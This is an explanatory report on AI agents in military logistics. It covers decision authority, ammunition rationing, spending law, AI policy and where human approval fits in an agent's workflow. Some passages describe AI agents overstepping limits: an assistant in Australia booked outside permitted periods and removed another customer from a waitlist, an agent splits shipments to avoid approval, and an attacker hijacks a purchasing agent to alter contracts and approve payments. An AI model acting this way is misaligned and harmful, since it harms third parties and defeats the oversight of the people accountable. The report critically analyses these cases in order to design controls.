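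According to its vendor, Tagup, the platform cut purchasing costs in medical logistics by 25 per cent and the amount of material handled by 30 per cent, "with no compromise to readiness". Any unit can cut costs by buying less, and the effect on readiness may not appear until casualties rise. A more convincing measure would be how often medical units ran out of an item before and after they adopted the software.

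The Army's evidence from the region is more limited. In Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026), Maj. Gen. Gavin Gardner, who commands the 8th Theater Sustainment Command in Hawaii, said that his staff use AI to analyse demand and choose which supplies to store forward, since the Army can't store everything there. He gave no measurements.

Gardner's command is also testing autonomous boats that would carry out the plans. The U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics* describes a trial in which soldiers planned several missions in advance and the boats then executed them while a person supervised. Gardner would like 30 to 100 such vessels spread around the region, but US maritime law still requires a minimum crew outside tests and pilot programmes.

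The drone boats are meant to fill a shortage of watercraft that planning software cannot fix. The Army had about 70 watercraft in the Pacific in 2024, and fewer than 40 per cent were fit for their missions, down from more than 70 per cent in 2020, according to Army Times' *Army wants up to 100 drone boats to fill watercraft gap* (2026). That leaves fewer than 28 usable vessels. A solver that used the inventory count would plan with at least two and a half times the real capacity.

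## What decision authority means in military logistics

Decision authority in military logistics is the power to order an action, such as sending five trucks or eight to an artillery unit. A named person holds this power and answers for its use. When officials say that a human will keep the final decision, they usually mean that this power will stay where it is now. That is easy to promise on paper, because no army gives an AI agent a rank or a signature, but it is harder to say what the person must do to count as having made the decision.

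Authority usually comes with several other things, including responsibility, and an AI agent can separate them. In a US brigade, the support battalion's ammunition officer has the authority to compare each request for shells with the stock, change it if necessary and direct the delivery. The brigade commander is responsible for whether the guns have shells, even if she never saw the request. Army commanders can delegate authority, but they stay responsible for the result.

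A sergeant who has run ammunition points for 15 years may know that the stock count is wrong, but his expertise doesn't authorize him to release ammunition. Control is the practical ability to make something happen or stop it. A clerk with a system login has it, and so does an AI agent with an ordering tool.

Clicking "approve" only leaves a record. That record is good evidence of a decision if the person with authority clicked and knew what she was committing, but it looks the same if a clerk clicked for her while she was asleep.

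An AI agent can have considerable expertise and control while authority and responsibility stay with people who understand less and less of what they sign. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong.

Authority also has to include the power to reject a recommendation. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard argues that if the government punishes a commander who ignored an AI system's advice and was then defeated, later commanders will follow the advice blindly. Supply officers face the same pressure. An officer who sends eight trucks when the software recommended five has to explain three wasted trips if the extra trucks weren't needed, while one who sends five can blame the software if the guns run out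 of ammunition.

### Who gets the shells

Decision authority is easiest to see when supplies are short. The U.S. Army's munitions doctrine, *ATP 4-35* (2023), sets out two rates for rationing ammunition. The required supply rate is the number of rounds per weapon per day that units estimate they need to fight without restriction. The controlled supply rate is the number the theatre can support with its stocks, storage, labour and transport.

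To calculate the required rate, each unit's operations staff estimates how many targets its weapons will face on an average day and how many rounds those targets will take. The commander approves the figure, and each higher headquarters reviews and adjusts it, then adds it to the figures from other units. If the total is more than the supply system can deliver, the operations staff of the theatre's army headquarters sets a controlled rate, with advice from the logisticians. The commander then decides who receives the ammunition, based on the mission's priorities.

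Suppose three battalions with 18 guns each want 100 rounds per gun per day, or 5,400 rounds in all. The theatre can supply 3,240, which is 60 per gun. The commander could give every gun 60, or she could give 100 per gun to the battalion supporting the main attack and 40 per gun to the other two. Both plans use all 3,240 rounds. Software can work out both instantly, but somebody has to be willing to order two battalions to fight on 40 rounds per gun if the second is chosen.

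The controlled rate then binds everyone below. A division commander who receives a rate of 60 can't set 70 for her own units, but she can set 50, which keeps back 180 rounds a day for each battalion. The doctrine advises commanders to hold some rounds in reserve. A unit that wants to draw more than its rate needs permission from the next headquarters up.

An agent without this number will plan badly. The battalion in the earlier resupply example wanted 5,400 rounds for three days, but at a controlled rate of 60 it can count on only 3,240. It already has 3,900 on hand or in transit, so the order for five trucks should not be sent. Staffs publish the rate in the operations order, but an agent with access only to stock records would not see it and would still draft the truck order.

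Human planners can also overlook supply limits. In *Black on Ammo Green on Forecasting*, a division's artillery staff describe an exercise for which they carefully forecast their use of guided rockets in each phase but did not anticipate that a controlled supply rate would limit the most important types.

U.S. Army doctrine already covers software in one respect, by requiring planners to "apply judgment to any automated estimates" of the required rate. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what that judgment should consist of, which the doctrine doesn't explain.

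### Money and property

Spending money requires a different kind of authority, and a civilian contracting officer may have more of it than a general. Only a contracting officer can sign most US government contracts. That authority comes from a warrant, a written certificate that sets its limits, often as a sum of money. A deal made by someone without that authority does not bind the government unless an authorised official later ratifies it. A company that ships 500 alternators because an AI agent emailed an order may therefore have trouble getting paid.

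The bill can't be paid until another person, the certifying officer, confirms that the payment is correct and legal. Federal law makes her personally liable for the payment, so she may have to repay the government if it was improper. The government can release her from the debt if she relied on official records and could not have found the error with reasonable diligence. That exception is harder to apply when an agent writes some of the records. For example, it is unclear how carefully she must check a delivery record that software produced by matching two spreadsheets.

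Another law allows the Pentagon to designate officials who must repay a bad payment if they negligently gave the certifying officer wrong information. An AI agent can't repay money, so if it supplies the information, the Pentagon would have to designate a person to be responsible for it.

The US Army separates two duties for equipment and stocks. An accountable officer keeps the formal property records, while the people who use or store the items are responsible for looking after them. If an investigation finds that a soldier's negligence caused a loss, the Army can make the soldier pay, usually up to one month's basic pay. In the earlier fuel example, the agent removed a duplicate 20,000 litres from its own calculation, which affected nobody's accounts. Correcting the official record would have changed figures that a named officer has to defend.

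These rules are decades older than AI agents. They work reasonably well for agents because they hold a person responsible for what he or she signed, with the possibility of losing money or a job.

### Work that only officials may do

US law also reserves some work for government employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 calls such work "inherently governmental". It includes binding the United States by contract and exercising ultimate control over government property and funds. It normally excludes giving officials advice or recommendations and routine internal work such as running a warehouse. This definition is in statute, not just in the federal purchasing regulation, which the White House began rewriting in 2025.

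A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office limits how much discretion contractors may exercise. They may make choices if existing rules set a range of acceptable decisions and officials supervise the results. They may also develop options. But their part may not be so extensive, or their product so close to final, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision.

The letter is about contractors, and an agent that an agency runs for itself is not a contractor. It is less clear whether the letter applies when a company operates the agent as a service, because the company is then doing the work through its software. Either way, the test suits agents well. Under it, an agent could clearly draft an order for a supply officer, but probably could not prepare 400 orders a day for an officer with time to read 20.

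### Which AI policies reach logistics

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, barely applies to logistics. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to an autonomous boat that delivers shells or an AI agent that orders them. The long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons have the same focus on weapon systems.

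The Pentagon formally adopted five AI ethics principles in February 2020 and said then that they would apply to non-combat work as well as combat (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). The principles call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel must exercise appropriate judgment, remain responsible for how they use AI, and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. In *Responsible AI*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says it is responsible for turning the principles into policy, tools and training.

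Their standing is now uncertain. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy memorandum that does not mention them. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

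Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the memorandum doesn't explicitly withdraw the older preference for human control either, so commanders may interpret it differently or ignore it. The principles have lost their prominent backing but haven't been openly repealed.

The memorandum's most important order for logistics may be the one creating a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can therefore waive ethics principles and department directives, but not a certifying officer's liability, which Congress imposed. Phrases such as "any lawful use" don't remove that liability either, because a lawful use must also comply with spending law. A supply officer who wants to know which human decisions are safest from automation should look at the rules on public money before AI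 policy.

The memorandum also started two projects for agents. One, Enterprise Agents, is to produce a "playbook" for using agents in the department's internal work. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* includes logistics in that work, although the Department of War wrote only of "enterprise workflows". The memorandum doesn't specify who may approve an agent's proposals.

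The other project, Agent Network, launched in June 2026. Its agents search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". That promise was made at launch, and there is no evidence yet of how commanders use the options. The announcement covers battle management and targeting and does not mention supply.

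Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, discuss that announcement and warn that the presence of a human operator does not show that oversight is taking place. They also argue that introducing agents changes who decides what and who knows what, even if the formal chain of command stays the same.

Outside the flagship projects, it may be hard even to identify the person in charge. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official welcomes the ability of staff across the department to build their own agents, but admits that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told the outlet that the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns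 the call". If a supply sergeant builds an agent and is then posted elsewhere, the agent may keep drafting orders that nobody is responsible for.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI principles require clearly established human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout their life. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, applies the principles across British defence and requires its organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and kept in its revised 2024 strategy, also call for clear human responsibility. These texts aren't limited to weapons, so they also cover supply agents. They don't specify how much an officer must check before her approval counts.

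In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI, which dozens of countries have endorsed. The declaration is equally broad. The uses it covers include finance, payroll and personnel systems, according to a Pentagon article republished by the 315th Airlift Wing.

### An order in the night

A supply officer authorises an agent to order up to 20 truck alternators whenever stock falls to 11. The agent orders 20 while she is asleep. Did she decide to buy them?

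There is a good case that she did. She chose the item, the trigger and the ceiling, and she can withdraw the permission at any time. A commander who orders drivers to refuel whenever a tank is half empty has, in effect, decided on every refill. US payment law has a similar rule. Agencies may check only a sample of smaller bills, and a certifying officer who follows the sampling procedure in good faith is not liable for an error in a bill that nobody examined. The Defense Logistics Agency could not place thousands of automated orders a day if someone had to consider each one afresh.

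The argument against treating the order as her decision is that she set the limits and the agent chose the quantity within them. With a fixed formula, her rule and the stock count determine the order completely, so she could have worked it out in advance. A language model might order 5 alternators or 20, and might choose differently the next day with the same figures, as the models in the Beer Game experiments did.

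Orders within the ceiling can also add up to an excessive total. If a fault makes the agent overlook orders already on the way, it could order 20 alternators every night without exceeding the ceiling. After a month it would have ordered 600, which is 50 years' supply at the earlier demand forecast of about 12 a year.

It is fair to say that she decided if she would be willing to defend any order the limit allows, and the worst total it allows. A limit of 20 alternators a month would probably meet that standard, but 20 a night would not. She also needs the authority to set the limit. If the alternators come from an army warehouse, a supply officer can set it, but if they come from a company, someone with a contracting warrant has to take responsibility for it.

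### An hour of silence

Suppose that at 03:00 the agent drafts an order to send eight trucks to the guns. It messages the duty officer that the order will go out at 04:00 unless she objects. She doesn't, and the trucks leave.

Institutions sometimes treat silence as consent. NATO governments, for example, regularly adopt texts under a "silence procedure", in which a draft passes if no member objects by a deadline. If the duty officer agreed to such a rule, read the message and was content with it, she made a decision just as much as if she had pressed a button, and arguably did better than if she had pressed it without reading.

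When silence counts as approval, an agent cannot distinguish an officer who agrees from one who is asleep or whose network is down. NATO delegations, whose silence can also count as approval, know that a draft is coming and have staff to read it, but a duty officer at three in the morning may have 40 other messages. In contested logistics, an enemy can jam the network for an hour and cause the agent to treat her silence as consent. The law requires a contracting officer to sign contracts and a certifying officer to certify payments, and neither can do so by staying silent.

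If the duty officer never saw the message, the only person who made a decision was whoever set the rule that silence counts as approval. If that person had the authority to release eight trucks and would have accepted releasing them without anyone reading the message, the rule is equivalent to a standing limit on what can be sent without review, with an hour's delay. Otherwise, nobody with authority made the decision, even though the record will show that the order followed the correct procedure.

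### The missing option

The last case is the hardest, because the commander is awake, has the authority and makes a real choice. Her guns have 60 rounds a day instead of 100. An agent finds four ways to cope: share the shells equally, favour the main attack, delay the attack by a day, or borrow shells from a nearby allied brigade.

The agent drops the fourth option, getting artillery shells from the ally. Under US Army doctrine, small-arms ammunition and some pyrotechnics are the only ammunition routinely shared between forces that pool supplies. The agent treats this as a ban on sharing anything else, but "routinely" allows for exceptions, and an agreement with the ally might permit artillery shells. The commander therefore sees only three options and favours the main attack, which leaves the other two battalions with 40 rounds per gun.

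One answer is that she clearly decided. She could have rejected all three, asked what else the agent had considered, or called the allied commander herself, and she will answer for the result. The other is that the decision was not fully hers, because she would have borrowed the shells if she had known she could. Two battalions are short of ammunition because of how a language model interpreted one word, and no person made that judgment.

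Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, gives the fullest defence of the second answer. She is a philosopher who writes about agents that combine sensor data for targeting, and she limits her conclusion to lethal uses. Carried over to supply, her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person decides something only if her judgment is a real part of the explanation of why it happened. Being the last to sign is not enough.
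2. What she chooses depends mainly on the facts and options she receives.
3. When an agent prepares them, the agent chooses what to look for, what to leave out and when to consult a person.
4. People can't effectively supervise those choices, because there are too many of them and they happen too fast.
5. So her judgment is not a real part of the explanation, and her approval is a formality.

Davidovic supports the second premise with a comparison. A police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but anyone asking why he was charged would look first at what the police officer left out.

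The third premise is about how agents work. The model has to interpret even a written instruction to consult a human. If an agent must ask before placing an "unusual" order, the model decides which orders are unusual. It also breaks a commander's aim into smaller goals that she never stated, and its memory of past events can lead it to treat two similar situations differently.

Davidovic thinks that the judgment people exercise when they build and test an agent is too far from the outcome to explain it. She also argues that people could not monitor the agent as it runs, because only another AI system could keep up, and that system too would have to interpret what it saw.

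The most obvious objection is that human staffs have always framed options for commanders. Army doctrine requires munitions staffs to keep estimates that always include recommendations for the decisions they expect. The ammunition officer adjusts requests before passing them on. A colonel who presents three courses of action has usually rejected several others. If framing the options amounts to making the decision, generals have rarely decided anything, and an argument that implies this is probably wrong. Davidovic's own example strengthens the objection, because the police officer in it is human.

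One argument against letting AI agents frame a commander's options is that armies have always restricted who may do so. A staff officer is personally accountable, and his commander learns his biases, such as being too cautious about bridges. Other officers compete with him, and the operations officer will object if the logistics officer quietly drops a plan that she likes. If he hides something, the commander can dismiss him. The 2011 rule on contractors addresses the same concern by allowing them to develop options but not to pre-empt the official who chooses. Human framing was acceptable because other people supervised it, and using an agent can remove that supervision while the briefing looks much the same.

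However, a colonel's discarded ideas are usually lost, while a program can record everything an agent looked up and every option it wrote down. A commander can then ask for the rejected options and the reason for each. If the agent rejected borrowing shells from an allied brigade because doctrine does not allow it, an experienced officer would question that at once. The record doesn't help with options the agent never thought of, though colonels also miss options.

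Supply differs most from targeting on the fourth premise. A commander with seconds to approve a strike can't reconstruct how an agent put the evidence together. Most supply plans allow hours or days, so staff can check the quantities with simple arithmetic and telephone a battalion. If they use this time, their commander's judgment can remain part of the explanation for the plan. If they instead use the agent's speed to issue ten times as many plans with the same number of people, the fourth premise becomes true of supply as well.

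Rationing shells in a battle is the exception because time is short, the order is hard to reverse once the trucks have left, and the battalions limited to 40 rounds a gun may lose people as a result. Davidovic's argument applies almost fully there, even though Directive 3000.09 does not apply.

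## Which logistics tasks can be handed to agents

Most logistics work is routine, such as reordering truck parts, booking freight and answering questions about pay. Rationing shells in a battle is an extreme case. Many people in defence think AI agents can safely have more freedom in the routine work than they should have in targeting.

The idea of using new technology in logistics before combat predates today's agents. In Breaking Defense (2018), Brig. Gen. David Hodne of the US Army saw many good uses for it in sustainment but thought its use in close combat was "a ways off". The article recommended refining both the technology and the ethics in lower-risk support work before using the technology in battle. *Agentic Warfare*, a paper from Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, lists logistics among the functions that "can absorb more machine support sooner". It recommends more human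 judgement where a function is lethal, politically sensitive or likely to escalate a conflict. In *AI Beyond Weapons* (2023), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identified 18 military tasks outside the use of force to widen the diplomatic debate.

### The case for logistics first

Supporters could argue that ordering agents don't need the rules used for targeting, because logistics applies no force and someone notices its errors in time to reverse them. If an agent orders 50 alternators instead of 5, nobody gets hurt. A clerk notices when the crates arrive, and the warehouse returns the surplus or uses it up over the next few years. If an agent picks the wrong target, people die and the strike can't be undone. By this reasoning, applying the targeting rules to the ordering agent would waste a lot of staff time and protect almost nobody.

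*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) criticises loose talk about military AI but accepts that mission-support systems, such as automated aerial refuelling, will generally raise few ethical or legal problems. The main question for these systems is whether they work.

The argument is sound for alternators. It gets weaker as the supplies become scarcer, more urgent or more conspicuous.

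### Supply and the use of force

When shells are short, whoever allots them also decides which battalions can attack and which must hold on with 40 rounds a gun. The same is true of tank fuel and aircraft parts. An allotment may put soldiers in as much danger as a bad targeting decision, even though a supply agent fires no weapons and nobody records the allotment as a use of force.

Moving stock can also look like preparation for an attack. In January 2022, less than four weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, three US officials told Reuters in a report carried by VOA that Russia had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine. They saw this as a key sign of military readiness. An army on exercise has little use for large amounts of blood. But an official told CNN's Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance that the blood was not an absolute indicator of an invasion. Ukraine's defence ministry suggested that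 the reports might be part of Russia's information war, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*.

An agent that keeps field hospitals stocked during a border crisis might forecast a small chance of heavy casualties and send blood forward. This is sensible medical planning, but analysts on the other side would see only refrigerated trucks heading for the border. The agent's stock records contain nothing about how a rival government will interpret the trucks. The agent might also split the movement into 30 shipments, each small enough to need no approval. This task is plainly logistics, but by Scale AI's own rule it is also politically sensitive and needs more human judgement.

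A force planning an attack can reveal it through its supply build-up. An enemy who spots bridging equipment and fuel piling up behind one stretch of river can guess where the crossing will be. A planner who knows about the attack might accept a slower build-up to hide it, but an agent that minimises delivery time would not.

### What a later delivery cannot fix

Correcting a record is easier than undoing its effects. If an agent sends a garrison's winter fuel to the wrong valley in October, a clerk can fix the database in a minute, but once snow closes the pass, the garrison will be cold until spring. If a hospital runs out of blood during an attack, a delivery the next day is too late. If a medical evacuation helicopter collects a stable patient before one who is bleeding, the hour the bleeding patient loses cannot be recovered.

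Even a purchase can be hard to reverse. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, classes drafting an email as reversible but sending one outside the organisation as irreversible. By that standard, the ordering agent takes an irreversible step when it emails the supplier, before the supplier has begun to fill the order. The buyer may still be able to cancel, but that depends on the supplier.

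In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia made a different kind of irreversible error in a small civilian incident. It changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the removal, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). A military agent might similarly get its battalion the last alternator in the warehouse by cancelling another battalion's request. Its user would be pleased, but the other battalion would be short of a truck and would probably never see the agent's log.

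### Shortages that stay hidden

The clerk in the supporters' example notices the extra alternators because they take up space. A shortage is harder to notice, especially if nobody needs the missing parts yet.

Suppose an army keeps 60 alternators in reserve for war and uses one a month in peacetime. An agent told to cut waste reduces the reserve to 12, enough for a year of peacetime use. For years the results look excellent, with 80 per cent less stock and no unfilled requests. Then a war raises demand to nine a month. The 12 alternators last 40 days, but new ones take six months to arrive, so the army has none for more than four and a half months. The original 60 would have lasted until the delivery.

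Maintenance forecasts can have a similar blind spot. Wood and colleagues point out that the worst failures often destroy the machine along with its data. A model trained on the surviving records may therefore be good at predicting worn bearings but poor at predicting the faults that cause crashes. They add that the model may handle a war of attrition badly, where commanders might want only basic maintenance on vehicles they expect to lose soon.

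Deliberate fraud is even harder to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual job, so detection is delayed while other agents continue to rely on its output.

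### When people plan badly

Supporters reasonably reply that people make all these mistakes too. In late 1941 the German army left winter clothing in depots while trains carried fuel and ammunition towards Moscow, and tens of thousands of soldiers got frostbite. Today the Defense Logistics Agency has too little stock of about a fifth of its items. The division that sent four tankers to battalions with no room for the fuel did so without AI, and a pointless convoy endangers its drivers whether a person or an AI orders it.

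Slow planning also does harm. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how staff still coordinate ammunition resupply by voice, email and chat. A late plan can leave a gun without ammunition just as a wrong one can. A fair comparison would therefore measure agents against human planners who are sometimes late and sometimes wrong.

This is a strong argument for using agents, but a weaker one for letting them act alone. Suppose a resupply plan takes a staff six hours by hand, and an agent drafts it in two minutes. If an officer spends 20 minutes checking the draft, the army still gets about 94 per cent of the time saving.

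The case for letting software act is much stronger for small, frequent decisions. Spending two minutes on each of the Defense Logistics Agency's roughly 10,000 automated orders a day would take 42 people a full working day, and most of them would be looking at orders for cheap parts.

Forty copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at once, whereas 40 supply clerks tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that armed forces understand the flaws of their present methods better than those of AI decision support. They also warn that leaders may cut too many people and too much time from the process, which would leave the force less able to cope when the software fails. Even if an agent does better than the staff this year, in five years there may be no staff left to take over when it fails.

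### Four tests for a task

"Logistics" is too broad a category for deciding how much freedom an agent should have. Four questions about the particular task are more useful:

- Can someone undo the effect of an error, and until when?
- How soon would someone notice the error?
- What is the worst the agent could do before anyone stops it, counting all its actions together?
- Can a person check the result with much less effort than doing the work again?

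Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task that matter for delegation, including reversibility, how serious a failure would be, and how easily someone can verify the result. They don't include how long it takes to notice an error, but logistics tasks also need to be judged on it because so many logistics mistakes stay hidden.

The first two questions should be considered together, because whether an error can be reversed in practice depends on how often someone reviews the work. If a supplier ships an order after five days, a clerk who reviews orders every evening can cancel a bad one in time, but a clerk who reviews them once a week may be too late.

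A task is suited to action within limits if it does well on all four tests. If an error would be serious or permanent but a person can check the proposal first, the agent should only recommend. If the result is so hard to check that the person would have to either redo the work or trust the agent, the agent should stick to analysis, which means gathering facts, calculating consequences and flagging problems without ranking the choices.

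The table applies the tests to 11 tasks. The last column is a reasoned judgement, and no one has confirmed it by experiment.

| Task | Undoing an error | Noticing it | Worst error | Checking the result | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply: reorder common truck parts from an army warehouse | Return the surplus or use it up | Days | Some idle trucks, or surplus up to a monthly cap | Easy | Action within limits |
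| Supply: set wartime reserves of parts | Takes months or years | Perhaps only in war | Vehicles stand idle in mid-campaign | Staff can challenge the assumptions | Recommendation |
| Supply: ration scarce ammunition in battle | Impossible once units have fought | Hours | The enemy overruns a unit | Totals easy, priorities hard | Analysis only |
| Maintenance: book extra vehicle inspections | Cancel the booking | Days | Mechanics waste time | Easy | Action within limits |
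| Maintenance: skip an aircraft inspection | Impossible after a crash | Perhaps only when the part fails | The crew dies | Requires the inspection itself | Analysis only |
| Transport: plan convoys in a war zone | Hard after departure | Hours | Drivers die, or the enemy learns the plan | Loads easy, threats harder | Recommendation |
| Medical: send blood towards the front | Hard, and blood expires | Days | Casualties go without, or a rival expects an attack | Quantities easy, political effect harder | Recommendation |
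| Medical: choose which casualty to evacuate first | Impossible | Minutes to hours | A preventable death | Too little time | Analysis only |
| Personnel: answer routine questions about pay and leave | Possible until the soldier acts on the answer | Days to months | A missed deadline or lost benefit | Easy if the answer links to the rule | Action within limits |
| Personnel: screen out candidates for promotion | Difficult | Perhaps never | Good soldiers leave, weak leaders rise | Requires reading the files | Analysis only |
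| Finance: pay suppliers | Recover the money, if possible | Weeks | Large-scale fraud | Easy for a single bill | Recommendation |

An agent could use the same failure forecast to add aircraft inspections or to skip them. If it can only add inspections, a bad forecast wastes a mechanic's time, but if it can also skip them, a bad forecast can cause a crash. Agents should therefore be allowed to add safety checks well before they are allowed to remove any.

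Evacuation is the most debatable entry. A dispatcher with 30 casualties and two helicopters also makes mistakes, and a quick recommendation might save lives. If realistic trials showed that dispatchers lost fewer patients when they had an agent's ranking, the task should move up to recommendation. Other tasks can also change category. Reordering truck parts is usually a minor matter, but for a garrison under siege, each wrong crate takes the place of food or ammunition.

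Some tasks should not go to an agent. The five countries' agencies advise organisations to consider removing low-value processes before automating them. For example, if nobody reads a weekly report, the army can stop writing it instead of assigning it to an agent.

### The Human Resources Command agents

Salesforce announced in *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce* (2026) that the command, which handles personnel assignments, promotions, benefits and records, would use Salesforce's AI agents to answer routine questions, summarise case histories, find relevant policy and help route cases. According to Salesforce, the command's specialists keep the authority to decide complex or sensitive matters.

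These claims come from Salesforce, and Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*, also attributes the news of the approval to the company. The approval is mainly about data security. DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD* (2026) explains that the platform received an Impact Level 5 rating, which allows it to hold sensitive but unclassified data. A secure system can still give wrong answers, and the announcement includes no error rate. Salesforce (2026) says the Pentagon can now use the company's agents in logistics too, but the rating is not evidence that they can do logistics tasks such as planning a fuel delivery.

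The announced benefits are projections. Salesforce expects the underlying platform to save the command $6 million a year before any agent goes into use. It also projects more than 55 million agent conversations a month, but DefenseScoop reports the same number as an estimate of the command's current volume. That would be about six conversations a month for each of the 9.2 million people the command serves. The command resolves 600,000 cases a year, or 50,000 a month, so 55 million conversations a month is hard to believe as a current workload and looks high even as a forecast.

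Answering routine questions does fairly well on the four tests, but wrong answers to a few of them can have permanent consequences. US soldiers can transfer their education benefits to a spouse or child only while they are still serving. If an agent tells a sergeant that she can do it after she leaves, she may discover the mistake too late. Wood and colleagues warn that language models can replace a legal term with one that means nearly the same in ordinary speech but something different in law. "Retired" and "separated", for example, both describe people who have left the Army, but often with very different benefits. The agent should quote and link to the rule, and pass to a person any question where a wrong answer could make someone permanently lose a benefit.

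The agent's case summaries may be riskier than its answers. Salesforce expects the summaries to support more than 1,500 cases a day and to spare front-line analysts from reading long case histories. If the agent leaves out a medical report from six years ago, a specialist may decide the case without knowing about it.

Using agents for highly sensitive data, as the command intends, also conflicts with the five countries' guidance, which recommends them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote that guidance. Salesforce says the command's agents can reach only approved data and must follow prescribed workflows, which reduces the risk but doesn't make the data less sensitive.

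Germany's armed forces use a similar assistant, iFinder, to search documents and generate text. Its vendor says it cannot invent facts because it works from validated data. Wood and colleagues consider this almost certainly false, since a language model can still misstate a correct document, and they call language models "highly risky" even for back-office work. They are less worried about GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that mostly finds policy documents for people to read themselves. Their judgment fits the four tests, because a reader can check a retrieved rule much more easily than a paraphrase.

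Human Resources Command is also bringing AI into its promotion boards for non-commissioned officers. Col. Tom Malejko, its chief talent analytics officer, said the system would help "screen out individuals that are not really competitive" so that board members could concentrate on the rest, MeriTalk reports. This would save time because the board would not read every file in full, but it could also let the board miss soldiers who were wrongly screened out. To check for such mistakes, the command could mix 100 screened-out files, unmarked, into a board's normal pile and count how many of those soldiers the board would have promoted.

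## Where to place the human in an agent's workflow

Once an armed force has decided how much freedom an agent should have with a task, it has to decide where in the work a person comes in, and what happens if that person does nothing. Most designs use one of four arrangements, or a mix of them:

1. The agent only advises. A person writes and sends every order.
2. The agent drafts each order and stops at an approval gate, which it cannot pass until an authorised person approves.
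3. The agent acts within standing limits, which someone has set in advance by quantity, cost, item or time. It has to ask before going beyond them.
4. The agent acts under supervision by exception. It goes ahead unless a person intervenes, and refers only unusual cases.

### One fuel request, four arrangements

The earlier example of the battalion with a long road move shows how these differ. At 20:00 on Monday the battalion has 30,000 litres of fuel. It will burn 14,000 by 20:00 on Tuesday and 9,000 a day after that. Its next convoy arrives at 20:00 on Thursday, but an agent calculates that the fuel will run out at about 14:40 that day. The remedy the agent ranks first is a tanker with 10,000 litres, which would leave the division's fuel point at 06:00 on Wednesday and arrive at 10:00.

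| Arrangement | What the agent does on Monday evening | If nobody responds | When a person can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Reports the shortage and lists remedies | No tanker leaves | Throughout, because a person writes the order |
| Approval gate | Drafts the order and waits | No tanker leaves | Before approving, or by cancelling before departure |
| Standing limit of 10,000 litres per battalion per week | Submits the order | The tanker leaves | When setting the limit, or by cancelling before departure |
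| Supervision by exception | Submits the order and displays it on a screen | The tanker leaves | By cancelling before departure, if someone is watching |

An officer who misses the message leaves the battalion without fuel under the first two arrangements, and may send a tanker that nobody needed under the other two. An army should choose partly by which of these mistakes is worse.

Where to place the human should also depend on how much time there is to decide. A tanker that leaves by 10:40 on Thursday still arrives before the fuel runs out. The supply officer therefore has more than two and a half days to approve the order, and an approval gate does no harm. If the agent had found the shortage at 10:00 on Thursday, she would have had 40 minutes, and a standing limit would look much better.

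The last two arrangements look the same on an ordinary day but differ when the agent makes a large mistake. If it confuses gallons with litres and orders 38,000 litres, the standing limit stops the order and a person has to review it. Under supervision by exception, the order goes out unless the officer happens to notice it or the software flags it as unusual.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes how a person can gradually shift from decision-maker to supervisor as software does more of the sorting and filtering. She keeps her authority but has less time to think. This is hardly a problem when she is reviewing an order for one tanker that leaves in a day and a half, but it would be if she had to review 200 such orders in a night.

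### Other scales of autonomy

Researchers have been grading automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. A recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), names five levels after the user's role, from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Approval on this scale is looser control than the term may suggest, because the approver deals only with failures and risky actions. The role combines an approval gate with standing limits.

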